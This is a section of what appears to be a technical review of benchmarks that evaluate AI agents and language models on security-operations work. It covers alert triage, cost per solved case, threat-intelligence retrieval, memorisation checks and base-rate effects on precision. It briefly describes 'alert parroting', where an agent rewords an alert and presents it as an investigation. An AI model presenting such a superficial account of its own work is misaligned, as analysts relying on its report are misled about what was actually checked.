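Despite such cases, the program agreed with security engineers on 91.3 per cent of findings, while the engineers agreed with each other on 94.2 per cent. The first figure may be slightly too high, because the *SIR-Bench* team chose the threshold that gave the best agreement with the same engineers' decisions. The team had first tried a language model for the matching, but people often disagreed with its decisions.

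The experts' lists are also uncertain. When two engineers each listed the novel findings for a case, on average 81.3 per cent of the findings that either listed appeared on both lists. An agent could therefore lose marks for omitting a finding that one of the experts would also have omitted.

#### A judge that starts from "nothing happened"

*SIR-Bench* does use a language model to judge whether the evidence supports the agent's verdict. The judge assumes that no security incident took place unless the report contains concrete evidence of one. This is meant to catch "alert parroting", where an agent rewords the alert and presents the result as an investigation. In the accountant's case, "a suspicious sign-in from Singapore" would get no credit, while a list of the files that the Singapore session opened might.

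The rule is stricter on escalations than on dismissals, because an agent that dismisses an alert without investigating it has already reached the conclusion the judge starts from. The first metric would still count the error if the alert was a real attack, but the judge could accept a lucky dismissal of a harmless alert as sound. *SIR-Bench* does not separately report how often this judge agrees with experts; the 91.3 per cent applies only to the word matching.

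Other evidence on language models as judges is fairly encouraging. In Anand and colleagues' test, the automatic grades for explanations were usually within a point of the researchers' own. Wu and colleagues relied on GPT-4o to compare answers with the key after checking a sample of its decisions by hand. But deciding whether two identifiers match is much easier than deciding whether a repair plan is complete, so good agreement on one task doesn't imply good agreement on the other.

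#### Results that do not add up

Amazon's agent recognised 97.1 per cent of the attacks and dismissed 73.4 per cent of the harmless cases. According to the paper, experienced analysts recognise 85 to 90 per cent of attacks and dismiss 70 to 80 per cent of harmless cases, but those figures come from SOC records, not from analysts working on the same cases.

The figures for depth are less reliable. The agent reportedly made at least five novel findings in 68.4 per cent of attack cases, but the highest figure for any of the four attack types is 61.2 per cent, and an overall share can't be higher than the highest share among its parts. The reported share with at least three novel findings is 64.6 per cent, but it can't be lower than the share with at least five. Weighting the four types by their number of cases gives about 45 per cent with five or more. The same calculation puts the average share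 of novel findings that the agent reported at about 34 per cent, compared with 41.9 per cent in the paper.

The type of log available also limits these scores. The agent could see only CloudTrail, Amazon's record of actions in a cloud account, which doesn't show what programs do inside a machine. For attacks that run malicious files, the agent reported 18 per cent of the novel findings.

### The cost of a solved case

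An agent can usually make more searches at extra cost, so two models with the same score may differ greatly in price. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) measured cost on two public tests, Cybench and Boss of the SOC (BOTS) v1. Cybench is a set of hacking challenges. BOTS v1 is a 2017 competition from the SIEM vendor Splunk, with 31 scored questions about two attacks on a fictional company. The questions are worth 10,300 points in total, and a wrong answer reveals a hint that reduces the points still available.

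Kassianik and colleagues also gave models the BOTS questions without tools, so the models could not see the logs. The first three results columns show the percentage of points, and the last shows the published cost with tools.

| Model | With tools | No tools, earlier answers supplied | No tools, question only | Cost per 1,000 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.9 | 74.8 | 50.0 | $2.98 |
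| GPT-5.6 Terra | 92.1 | 39.3 | 18.4 | $3.55 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4 | 77.2 | 50.5 | $4.70 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4 | 19.9 | 14.6 | $3.52 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 83.7 | 18.9 | 13.1 | $3.44 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0 | 62.1 | 54.9 | $6.76 |

GPT-5.5 got more than half the points without seeing any logs. The most likely explanation is that it had seen the questions or their answers in training, since both have been public for years. GPT-5.6 Luna scored similarly to GPT-5.5 with tools but got only 13.1 per cent from the question alone, so its score with tools is much better evidence that it can investigate. A SOC that looked only at the first column would miss this difference.

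The costs are useful for comparing models, but they seem to be about three times too high. Each model attempted every question three times, and the published cost appears to cover all three attempts, while the points are an average for one. On Cybench, for example, DeepSeek v4 Pro had a limit of $0.75 per challenge, so one attempt at all 39 challenges could have cost at most about $29, but the listed cost is $64.58. If the BOTS figures work the same way, Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $1 per 1,000 points. None of the figures include the cost of Splunk or of the time analysts would spend checking the answers.

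#### Whether a larger budget helps

Kassianik and colleagues argue that a larger budget helps more with hacking than with defence. They replayed each run as if it had stopped at $0.80 per question and compared the result with the full run. Claude Opus 4.8 gained 18.8 percentage points from the larger budget on Cybench but only 2.6 on BOTS. Doubling the BOTS limit for DeepSeek v4 Flash, from $2.10 to $4.20, raised its score by 0.9 points.

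The pattern doesn't hold for every model. GPT-5.5 gained 2.6 points on Cybench and 6.9 on BOTS. Claude Opus 4.8 had also reached 91.3 per cent on BOTS within the smaller budget, so it had little room to improve. On the Cyber Defense Benchmark, where scores are far from the maximum, the most expensive model did best. According to Black Hat MEA, Claude Opus 4.6 found twice as many events as GPT-5 at 17 times the cost per run.

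Bianco (2026), in *Choose your fighter*, also found that more reasoning often raised the cost without improving the results, and sometimes made them worse. He tested 66 combinations of model and reasoning setting at the security firm Cisco Talos. The models examined 80,054 log records and judged how likely the logs were to be artificial. The logs were always artificial, so a model that called everything artificial would have scored perfectly. Bianco's measure of consistency, the gap between a model's median score and its worst, could be useful in other tests because an average can hide an occasional very bad investigation.

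Scores can differ a lot between runs, even under the same model name. When Kassianik and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol again after OpenAI had verified their account, its BOTS score fell from 91.4 to 78.8 per cent. Its Cybench score rose from 9.4 to 87.2 per cent because the model no longer refused most of the challenges. They can't tell whether the verification caused the drop on BOTS or something else changed in the meantime. The drop is larger than the gap between the first and fifth models in the table.

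### SentinelLABS's critique

*LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)*, by SentinelLABS, the research team of the security firm SentinelOne, reviews ExCyTIn-Bench and three other benchmarks, including CTIBench and CyberSOCEval, which test knowledge of threat intelligence. Its main objection is that they measure separate tasks instead of the work of a SOC. The benchmarks supply the question and the data, whereas analysts have to decide what to ask, which alerts can wait and when to call for help. None of the four measures how quickly a team detects or contains an attack.

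SentinelLABS considers ExCyTIn-Bench the most realistic of the four, but calls it a "Microsoft snow globe" because it has one fictional company, eight known attacks and tidy logs. Real organisations often use several cloud providers and have badly configured sensors. SentinelLABS also objects that language models write the questions and grade the answers, that the grader may come from the same company as the model being tested, and that the results have no confidence intervals.

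Wu and colleagues do not seem to have replied directly, and later results address only some of these points. The main table in the ICML version still has no confidence intervals, though the rise from 0.368 to 0.606 is too large to be sampling error. An Anthropic model now has the best score even though the grader comes from OpenAI, so favouritism towards OpenAI's models did not decide first place. Newer benchmarks have also shown that grading doesn't always require a language model. Chona and colleagues match times, and Kassianik and colleagues use the competition's own answers and points.

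SentinelLABS's conclusion that skill at mathematics and programming helps models little in security work now looks too strong. It rested partly on low ExCyTIn-Bench scores in 2025, and general-purpose models with more reasoning have since raised the best score by almost two-thirds. Microsoft found that GPT-5 did nearly 19 per cent worse at lower reasoning settings.

The objection about a single company is harder to answer with a public benchmark. CrowdStrike's *Expanding AI Benchmarks in Cybersecurity Beyond Vulnerability Discovery* similarly argues that a bank and a hospital face different threats and need different tests. Microsoft has announced a version of ExCyTIn-Bench that would build questions from the threats in each customer's own tenant. This would be closer to the customer's work, but the questions would presumably still come from alerts, so the test would leave out intrusions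 that the customer's detectors had missed.

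## Retrieval and use of threat intelligence

The analyst on the accountant's case has to look beyond the firm's own logs to find out who has used the Singapore address before. The answer may be in a security company's report or a public catalogue, or it may not be recorded anywhere. Software for such questions usually relies on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches a collection of documents and gives the best matches to a language model that writes the answer.

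A retrieval tool's answer may be wrong because the search missed the right report, the model misread it, or the report is out of date. A test can therefore measure whether the search found the right report, whether the answer follows from it, and whether the answer is correct and current. A tool that does well on one of these measures may still do poorly on the others.

### Recall at k and reciprocal rank

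Suppose the analyst's library holds three reports about the group behind the address, and a search returns this list:

| Rank | Report | Relevant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A guide to blocking foreign sign-ins | No |
| 2 | A report that lists the address as one of the group's servers | Yes |
| 3 | A report on a different group that uses servers in Singapore | No |
| 4 | A report on the same group under another name | Yes |
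| 5 | A review of VPN products | No |

Recall at k is the share of all relevant documents that appear in the first k results. Here it is 0 at k = 1, 1/3 at k = 3 and 2/3 at k = 5, because the third relevant report is not on the list. The choice of k matters in RAG because the model receives only the first few results, often five.

Reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant document, so here it is 1/2. Averaging it over many questions gives the mean reciprocal rank. Documents after the first relevant one don't affect reciprocal rank. If the report in fourth place dropped to fortieth, reciprocal rank would still be 1/2, but recall at 5 would fall from 0.67 to 0.33. Reciprocal rank therefore suits questions that one document can answer, such as who owns an address. Recall is better for a profile of a group, which may need every report. Some researchers use a simpler measure,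 the hit rate, which is the share of questions for which the search finds the right evidence.

### Groundedness

An answer is grounded if the retrieved documents support it. Suppose the report in second place dates from 2023, and the hosting company has since given the address to a VPN provider. If a model answers "this address is one of the group's servers", its answer is grounded but now wrong. An analyst who trusted it might treat the accountant's own VPN connection as a break-in. The evaluator needs an answer key with dates to catch this error, because the report supports the wrong answer.

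In *Advancing Autonomous Incident Response*, Tellache, Amara Korba and colleagues (2025) tested a system on 100 real alerts from their company's SIEM. The system looks up addresses and files in VirusTotal, a database of malicious ones, searches a collection of threat reports, and proposes a response. Three language models graded the results from 1 to 5. Groundedness averaged between 4.2 and 4.5, but the relevance of the retrieved material to the alert averaged only 3.2 to 3.6. Many proposals were thus well supported by documents that had little to do with the alert.

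Tellache and colleagues attribute the low relevance partly to false alarms, which had no matching intelligence to retrieve. They add that in these cases the system wrote coherent answers that were not based on the retrieved material. Such answers should have lowered the groundedness grades, so the graders may have been too generous. On ten simulated alerts, a human expert's grades for groundedness averaged 4.1, while the models' averaged 4.6 to 4.8. None of the grades measured whether the proposed response was correct.

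### CTIConnect

*CTIConnect* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much retrieval helps with threat-intelligence questions. Its 1,860 questions are based on 321 reports from 35 sources and on four public catalogues: MITRE ATT&CK, CVE (individual software vulnerabilities), CWE (types of weakness) and CAPEC (patterns of attack).

Ten language models answered in up to three ways. From memory, they saw only the question. With ordinary RAG, a program turned the question into a numerical vector and retrieved the texts with the most similar vectors. The third way used retrieval built for the domain, which differed by type of task:

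- To link two catalogues, the model first rewrites the entry in the vocabulary of the other catalogue, and the program searches for that.
- To match a passage from a report with catalogue entries, the model splits the passage into separate actions, and the program searches for each one.
- To combine several reports, a program extracts the names of attackers, malware and so on, merges different names for the same thing, and ranks reports by the names they share. It uses BM25, the search formula that Freitas and colleagues adapted for ranking incidents.

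The table gives the average score of the ten models on a subset of 691 questions. The first six tasks are scored by F1, and a language model grades the last three.

| Task | Questions in full set | From memory | Ordinary RAG | Domain retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability to type of weakness | 290 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| Type of weakness to a vulnerability | 308 | 0.02 | 0.61 | 0.94 |
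| Attack pattern to ATT&CK technique | 261 | 0.06 | 0.69 | 0.98 |
| Type of weakness to attack pattern | 280 | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.97 |
| Report passage to ATT&CK techniques | 160 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Report passage to types of weakness | 220 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Several reports to an attacker's profile | 135 | not tested | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Several reports to a malware family's history | 95 | not tested | 0.35 | 0.39 |
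| Several reports to a campaign's timeline | 111 | not tested | 0.57 | 0.63 |

Domain retrieval nearly solved the four catalogue tasks, but these least resemble an analyst's daily work, because the catalogues' owners already publish most of the links. On tasks that involve reports, it raised scores by between 0.03 and 0.12.

Retrieval made some models perform worse. GPT-5 identified the ATT&CK techniques in a passage with an F1 of 0.83 without retrieval but only 0.74 with ordinary RAG, because its answers included wrong entries from the search. Domain retrieval raised its F1 to 0.90. But when identifying types of weakness in a passage, five of the ten models did worse with domain retrieval than with ordinary RAG.

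#### Evidence found and evidence used

Cheng and colleagues also report the hit rate for one model, GPT-4o, so readers can see how much of the loss comes from the search.

| Type of task | Hit rate, ordinary | Hit rate, domain | Answer score, ordinary | Answer score, domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linking two catalogues | 84.5% | 98.5% | 0.68 | 0.98 |
| Report passage to catalogue | 79.0% | 89.0% | 0.61 | 0.66 |
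| Combining several reports | 73.3% | 76.3% | 0.53 | 0.57 |

For questions that linked catalogues, ordinary RAG found the right entry 84.5 per cent of the time, but GPT-4o's F1 was only 0.68. RAG often retrieved several similar entries alongside the right one, such as "out-of-bounds read" next to "out-of-bounds write", and the model picked the wrong one. For questions about report passages, domain retrieval raised the hit rate by 10 points but F1 by less than 5, so better search alone would not fix most of the errors.

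Models differ in how well they use retrieved evidence. In a test on 100 selected cases, when the search had returned the right evidence, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 89 per cent, while the small models Llama 3 8B and Phi-4 scored 61 per cent.

Standard search improvements helped less than domain retrieval. Using a second model to reorder the top 50 results raised GPT-4o's F1 on the catalogue tasks from 0.68 to 0.71. Searching in up to three rounds, each building on the last, raised it to 0.73.

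#### Several names for one attacker

Security companies name attackers independently, so one Russian state-sponsored group appears in reports as APT29, Cozy Bear and Nobelium. An analyst who searches for "Cozy Bear" also wants the reports on Nobelium, but ordinary RAG compares the wording of texts and may rank the Nobelium reports below those on other groups. Advertisements and menus on web pages also distort the comparison. In tasks that combine several reports, the right documents ranked 9.2 on average with ordinary RAG, outside the first five.

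Merging the names helped most with attackers' profiles, where the average score rose from 0.52 to 0.64. Extracting the names from all 321 reports cost about $24 with GPT-4o, or $1.40 with a smaller model, which lowered the scores by an average of only 1.6 points.

In one example, the search started from a 2023 report on the Magniber ransomware and found two older reports, from 2017 and 2021, that ordinary RAG missed. Together, the three reports show that the ransomware was in use for six years while its operators changed targets and ways of breaking in.

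This test may underestimate the problem of attackers having several names. Cheng and colleagues also merged each attacker's names when they grouped the reports to write the questions. If a report used a name that nobody had yet linked to the attacker, it would be missing from the answer key, and failing to find it would not lower a search's score.

### Facts, mappings and reports

Three earlier benchmarks test how well a model uses threat intelligence, but not how well it searches for it. *CTIBench* (Alam, Bhusal and colleagues, 2024) combines multiple-choice questions about security facts with tasks such as matching a vulnerability to a type of weakness, extracting ATT&CK techniques from a description, and identifying the attacker described in a report.

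Some of the multiple-choice questions test memory of a catalogue's wording more than understanding. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example "Which mitigation strategy aims to create an allowlist for valid input?" None of the four options mentions an allowlist, which is a list of permitted values. All five models in the lab's data wrongly chose "Use canonicalized data".

*AthenaBench* (Alam, Bhusal and colleagues, 2025) updated these tasks and added one on choosing defences. It tested twelve models without web search, then gave GPT-5 web search for three of the tasks. All scores are percentages.

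| Task | Tests mainly | Questions | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | GPT-5 with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | Recall of facts | 3,000 | 85.2 | 92.0 | not tested |
| Vulnerability to type of weakness | Mapping | 2,000 | 71.3 | 71.6 | not tested |
| Vulnerability to severity score | Mapping | 2,000 | 84.7 | 85.4 | not tested |
| Attack scenario to ATT&CK technique | Mapping | 500 | 51.6 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
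| Attack scenario to ATT&CK defences | Mapping | 500 | 20.2 | 32.6 | 51.9 |
| Description of activity to attacker's name | Reasoning over a report | 100 | 35.0 | 39.0 | 63.0 |

Some of these percentages are easier to reach than others. For severity, Alam and colleagues divide the average error in points by 7.7 (the range of scores in the data, from 2.3 to 10) and subtract the result from 1. GPT-5 scored 85.4 per cent, so its answers were off by 1.1 points on average. A program that answered 6.15, the middle of the range, for every vulnerability would be off by at most 3.85 points, so it would score at least 50 per cent.

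Naming the attacker also depends partly on memorization. The questions omit the attacker's name but keep the names of its malware, so a model that has memorized who uses a rare program needs little reasoning. Web search raised GPT-5's score by 24 points, but the benchmark does not record whether the model inferred the answer from the evidence or found the original report. With only 100 questions, the four-point gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5 could easily be due to chance.

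*CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025) tests how well a model understands a threat report. The model receives the complete report and answers multiple-choice questions about it, such as which techniques the attacker used or which industry was the target. There are 588 questions on 45 reports, and a question may have several correct options. A model gets credit only if it selects all the correct options and no others, so choosing A and C when the answer is A, C and D scores zero.

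Models answered between 43 and 53 per cent of the questions fully correctly when given the reports as page images, and scored 5 to 10 percentage points higher with extracted text. Guessing would score about 1.7 per cent. One question depended on a screenshot of malicious QR codes. All six models answered it correctly from the images alone, but only three did when given the text as well, apparently because the extra text interfered.

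These scores are from models released before GPT-5, and newer ones would probably do better. Deason and colleagues warn that the scores do not predict accuracy in a working SOC, where the available information may be quite different. Even a perfect score would not show that a model could find the right report. *AttackSeqBench* (2025) also uses reports, but tests whether models understand the order of an attacker's steps.

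### Memorised catalogues and dated questions

ATT&CK, CVE and CWE are public, so language models have probably been trained on much of their content. A model may therefore answer a question about technique T1078 correctly without retrieving anything, and a test of a RAG system would then overstate how much the search contributed.

This risk is high when the questions come straight from a catalogue. *MITRE-SAGE* (Habibzadeh, Feyzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2026) introduced MITRE-QA, which has 3,000 questions in eight tasks. For five of the tasks, a program fills in question templates with catalogue entries and the links between them, so many of the answers are already on public web pages.

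#### Closed-book controls

In a closed-book control, the model answers the same questions with search switched off, as when Kassianik and colleagues gave models the BOTS questions without the logs. Borah, Alam and Rastogi ran this control on Llama 3 8B in *Adapting Large Language Models to Emerging Cybersecurity using Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025). They used one set of 103 multiple-choice questions about types of weakness and another of 466 true-or-false questions about vulnerabilities. The search collection for the second set consisted mainly of entries from 2024.

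| Setting | Types of weakness | Individual vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 85.4% | 59.2% |
| Ordinary RAG | 86.4% | 57.6% |
| Vector and keyword search combined | 92.2% | 62.5% |
| Combined search that also matches CVE numbers | not tested | 72.7% |
| Context prepared by hand | not tested | 82.8% |

Ordinary RAG raised the model's accuracy from 85.4 to 86.4 per cent, a gain of one correct answer, and the combined search added six more.

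On questions about individual vulnerabilities, the model in the control without retrieval answered "false" every time and scored 59.2 per cent, because that share of the statements was false. Ordinary RAG scored slightly lower, at 57.6 per cent. Comparing this only with the 50 per cent expected from random guessing would wrongly suggest that retrieval had helped.

The answer key can also be doubtful. As an example of a model error, Borah and colleagues cite an answer of "false" to the statement that a vulnerability affects Firefox for iOS. The retrieved text names Focus for iOS, a different Mozilla browser, so the model's answer appears to be right.

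A very low closed-book score also needs checking. On CTIConnect, GPT-4o's F1 for matching vulnerabilities to types of weakness was 0.08 from memory, and GPT-5's was 0.15. On AthenaBench, which has nearly the same task, both models answered more than 71 per cent of questions correctly without search. The benchmarks use different vulnerabilities and metrics, but those differences can hardly explain such a large gap. CTIConnect's prompts or its method of matching answers may have lowered the models' scores.

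The low closed-book score is more surprising because CTIConnect's domain retrieval relies on the model to rewrite a vulnerability's description in CWE's vocabulary. A model that can turn a description into "out-of-bounds write" should often be able to name the category too. If the closed-book scores are too low, retrieval adds less to the catalogue tasks than the table suggests.

#### Questions from after training

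Another way to detect memorisation is to ask about things the model can't have seen in training, such as vulnerabilities published after its training data ends. If the model does much better on older questions than on newer ones of the same difficulty, it probably memorised some of the older answers.

AthenaBench's vulnerabilities date from January to July 2025. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, still matched most of them to the right type of weakness. It must have inferred the type from the descriptions and what it had learned about the categories in general, as an analyst would with a new vulnerability.

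The date filter for attack techniques is weaker. Alam and colleagues include any ATT&CK entry that MITRE created or modified between January 2024 and July 2025, so an entry that has been public for years can pass after a small edit. They used GPT-5 to rewrite the entries as short scenarios, which makes the original wording harder to recognise, but a model may still have learned in training which defences MITRE lists for a technique.

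A fixed date range also stops working as newer models come out. *MiST* (September 2026) still uses CTIBench and AthenaBench to test a security model, although models from 2026 may well have been trained on vulnerabilities from early 2025. AthenaBench can generate new questions from live sources, but scores on different editions would then not be strictly comparable. Web search creates a further problem because it gives the model access to pages published after training. In one published example, GPT-5 found the right defence on the ATT&CK website, the source of the answer key, which makes the question a fair test of looking things up but not of reasoning.

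Cheng and colleagues also compared older and newer questions, using material from 2008 to 2025. They split each task at its median date, report that scores on the two halves typically differ by no more than 2 points, and conclude that their findings will carry over to new material. But the models may have seen much of the newer half in training, because the split is at the median date rather than at each model's training cutoff. The comparison therefore can't rule out memorisation.

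The published figures also only partly support the conclusion. For identifying ATT&CK techniques in report passages, scores were about 5 points lower on the newer questions in all three settings. When models answered from memory, for example, the score fell from 0.63 to 0.58. With 24 older and 36 newer questions, this difference could be due to chance. For matching vulnerabilities to types of weakness, ordinary RAG scored 0.97 and 1.00 on the two halves, while none of the ten models scored above 0.75 in the main results. Cheng and colleagues do not explain this discrepancy.

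### CyberThreat-Eval

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Microsoft, built the *CyberThreat-Eval* benchmark from the daily work of analysts who write threat reports for customers. It follows the three stages of that work: choosing which articles deserve attention (triage), looking for more material (deep search) and drafting the report. They tested GPT-4o, o3-mini, and versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini further trained on Microsoft's security data. All of these models are now old, so the results are more useful for showing which stages are hard than for judging current models.

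#### Triage

In this benchmark, triage means accepting or rejecting articles, not alerts. Experts judged 488 articles, and the published precision and recall imply that the experts accepted 99. The counts below are calculated from those rates.

| Model and input | Articles accepted | Relevant, of 99 | Irrelevant, of 389 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, short description | 273 | 98 | 175 |
| GPT-4o, full article | 326 | 99 | 227 |
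| o3-mini, short description | 226 | 90 | 136 |
| o3-mini, full article | 242 | 92 | 150 |

GPT-4o missed almost no relevant articles, but nearly two-thirds of the articles it accepted based on their descriptions were irrelevant. When given the full text, it accepted a larger number of irrelevant articles, perhaps because a long article usually contains something that sounds important. The models also gave each accepted article a priority from 1 to 5 and matched the experts' choice 55 to 60 per cent of the time.

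#### Deep search

In the second stage, the model starts with one of 55 articles and searches the web for pages that add to it. GPT-4o found an average of 3.5 useful pages per article and o3-mini found 3.0, while the two models with extra training found 0.4 and 0.2. Chen and colleagues suggest the extra training made those models more selective, possibly because they already contained more information about the incidents. But an analyst needs sources to cite, which information stored in a model doesn't provide.

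This measure counts useful pages without a list of all the pages worth finding, so it can't measure recall. It also doesn't account for rank. A language model classifies a page as useful if it contains facts, figures or analysis that the original article lacks. The model's instructions don't require the page to be about the same incident, so an article about an unrelated attack could count as useful.

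#### Drafting

For the draft, a model has to extract indicators of compromise, which are traces of an attack such as malicious addresses and file hashes (codes computed from a file's contents). GPT-4o did this with a precision of 0.82 and o3-mini with 0.85. In one error, a model reported a commit ID, which identifies a version of some source code, as the hash of a malicious file. The string was in the article, so a check that only looked for it there would have passed it. A SOC that searched its logs for this "hash" would find nothing and might wrongly conclude that it was safe.

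Identifying ATT&CK techniques was much harder. GPT-4o had a precision of 0.28 and a recall of 0.23, for an F1 of 0.25. The same model did far better on the other benchmarks, partly because they gave it less text to deal with:

| Benchmark | Input | GPT-4o's score without retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| AthenaBench | A short scenario that illustrates one technique | 52% correct |
| CTIConnect | A passage from a report | F1 of 0.60 |
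| CyberThreat-Eval | Incident articles, with 1,565 labels in total | F1 of 0.25 |

A SOC processing whole articles can expect results closer to the last row. The low score may partly reflect disagreement about the labels, because experts must judge which techniques an article describes and may leave out minor ones that a model includes.

The models explained how an attack happened better than they described who was behind it. GPT-4o's profiles of attackers scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 3.5 for its explanations of causes. The profiles were often a single correct sentence, without the group's history, usual targets and tools that an expert would have added. The published profile scores for o3-mini and the retrained GPT-4o differ by no more than 0.001 on any of the six criteria. Two different models are very unlikely to match so closely, so one set may be a copying error.

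Chen and colleagues also built an agent that checks details against outside databases such as VirusTotal and uses analysts' feedback. They write that the agent raised precision for indicators by 26 percentage points, but their table shows gains of about 2 to 5 points. For ATT&CK techniques, it raised o3-mini's precision from 0.35 to 0.42 but lowered its recall from 0.18 to 0.16, so F1 barely changed, at about 0.23. An analyst would have fewer wrong techniques to delete but slightly more missing ones to add.

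### Scores for documents and scores for answers

Most of these tests score only the final answer, even when a search takes place.

| Test | Search | Score for the documents found | Score for the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTIBench | None | None | Match with the key |
| AthenaBench | Web search in one extra test | None | Match with the key |
| CyberSOCEval | None, report supplied | None | All correct options and no others |
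| Borah and colleagues | Catalogue entries | None | Match with the key |
| Tellache and colleagues | Reports and VirusTotal | Relevance, graded 1 to 5 | Relevance and groundedness, graded 1 to 5 |
| CyberThreat-Eval, deep search | Web | Number of useful pages | None |
| CTIConnect | Catalogues and reports | Hit rate and average rank | F1 or a language model's grade |

CTIConnect comes closest to scoring a ranked list, but it gives the hit rate for only one model, and a few documents very far down the list can push up an average rank. None of the tests in the table reports mean reciprocal rank. To compare search tools, a SOC would have to write its own questions, mark the relevant reports in its library and calculate recall at k. It could include questions that no report answers, to check whether the model responds that it found nothing.

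Analysts also use threat reports to write detection rules. *CTI-REALM*, by Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues, tests whether an agent can do this. The agent reads reports, explores the available logs and writes a rule, which the researchers check against staged attacks on Linux machines and cloud systems. The agent also earns marks for intermediate steps. If it misunderstands a report, its rule may read well but fail to detect the attack, and comparing the rule's wording with the report could miss this error.

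## From a test score to missed attacks and analyst workload

A SOC choosing a triage tool needs to use the published scores to estimate how many attacks the tool will miss in the SOC's own queue and how many harmless alerts analysts will have to investigate. Both numbers depend on how common attacks are in that queue, and attacks may have been much more or less common in the test data.

### Precision at a different prevalence

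As attacks get rarer, precision falls even if recall and the false-positive rate (the share of benign alerts that a tool escalates) stay the same. To see by how much, suppose a share π of N alerts belong to attacks, and a tool has recall R and false-positive rate F. It escalates R × π × N attack alerts and F × (1 − π) × N benign ones. Precision is the first number divided by the sum of the two, and N cancels out:

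Precision = Rπ / (Rπ + F(1 − π))

This is a form of Bayes' theorem. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applies it to a hypothetical network with one security officer, a million log records a day and two intrusions a day. Each intrusion leaves traces in ten records, so π is 2 in 100,000.

| Recall | False-positive rate | Share of alarms that are real |
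|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 2% |
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 67% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 58% |

Making the false-positive rate 100 times lower raises the share of alarms that are real attacks from 2 to 67 per cent. If recall then falls by 30 points, the share drops only to 58 per cent. Axelsson concludes that the false-positive rate is the factor that limits an intrusion detector's performance, and expects a security officer who gets mostly false alarms to start ignoring all of them.

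### AIDA in a queue with few attacks

In the test by Tsegai and colleagues, AIDA escalated 218 of 225 attack alerts and 12 of 1,022 benign ones, so its recall was 96.9 per cent and its false-positive rate was 1.17 per cent. The table applies these rates to 10,000 alerts at different attack prevalences. The last column gives the negative predictive value (the share of dismissed alerts that are benign) of a program that dismisses every alert.

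| Attack alerts in 10,000 | Caught | False alarms | Precision | Negative predictive value, AIDA | Negative predictive value, dismissing everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,804 (as in the test) | 1,748 | 96 | 94.8% | 99.3% | 82.0% |
| 100 | 97 | 116 | 45.5% | 99.97% | 99.0% |
| 10 | 9.7 | 117 | 7.6% | 99.997% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 117 | 0.8% | 99.9997% | 99.99% |

When only 10 in 10,000 alerts are attacks, precision drops from about 95 to about 8 per cent, even though AIDA's error rates stay the same. Even with perfect recall, precision would be only 7.9 per cent. For half of the escalations to be real, AIDA would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, it would raise about one false alarm on the test's 1,022 benign alerts, so the test is too small to measure the rate reliably.

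At the same prevalence, a program that dismissed every alert would have a negative predictive value of 99.9 per cent while missing all ten attack alerts. Axelsson calls this the base-rate fallacy in reverse. When intrusions are rare, nearly every record without an alarm is harmless, however bad the detector is.

A precision of 8 per cent may still be acceptable, since analysts would have to read 127 alerts instead of 10,000. But the estimate is rough, because twelve false alarms are compatible with a true false-positive rate of 0.7 to 2.0 per cent, and so with a precision of about 5 to 13 per cent. It also assumes that benign alerts in the new queue are as easy to recognise as those in the test, most of which were mail logins and other routine events.

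### How common attacks are in real queues

Yang and colleagues measured prevalence at an American supercomputing centre, using 14.4 million network alerts from December 2020 to July 2022.

| Cause of the alert | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack | 3,948,645 | 27.4% |
| Benign trigger | 7,057,012 | 48.9% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.7% |

AIDA's error rates would give a precision of 0.6 per cent if only successful attacks count, and 97 per cent if failed attacks count too. Even the lower figure is probably too high, because it assumes that AIDA would dismiss failed attacks as reliably as mail logins. Most of the failed attacks were scans, and nearly all the attack alerts that AIDA correctly escalated in its test came from scans.

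These shares come from one open research network and cover only network alerts. Some of the unknown alerts may belong to undetected attacks. Prevalence was much higher in the Microsoft and Sophos data, where 13 to 34 per cent of cases counted as positive, but those companies used broader definitions or had already filtered the alerts. A SOC should therefore use the prevalence at the point in its own queue where it will run the tool.

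At the supercomputing centre, software blocked the sources of about 45 per cent of the alerts, which left nearly 13,800 a day for a team of nine. At AIDA's false-positive rate, about 160 of these would become false alarms. In *SherAgent*'s (2026) user study, analysts needed 10 to 20 minutes to investigate a high-severity alert. At that pace, the false alarms would take 27 to 54 hours of work a day.

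### The origin of "99% false positives"

Research on alert triage often cites a 99 per cent false-positive rate. For example, Wei and colleagues write in their CORTEX paper that empirical studies report rates approaching 99 per cent, citing a study by Alahmadi and colleagues. The figure comes from one lead analyst at a British security company, who told that study's interviewers that "99% of the alarms we generate are false positives".

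Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 people from seven SOCs, whom they recruited through professional contacts. They did not count alerts, so the rates they report are participants' estimates. In the survey, 14 of the 20 agreed that their tools often produce false positives, but estimates of how often differed widely. One participant said 1 in 100 investigated alerts was a real threat, and another said 50 in 200. Alahmadi and colleagues also concluded that the analyst's 99 per cent consisted mostly of benign triggers, where the tool had worked as intended.

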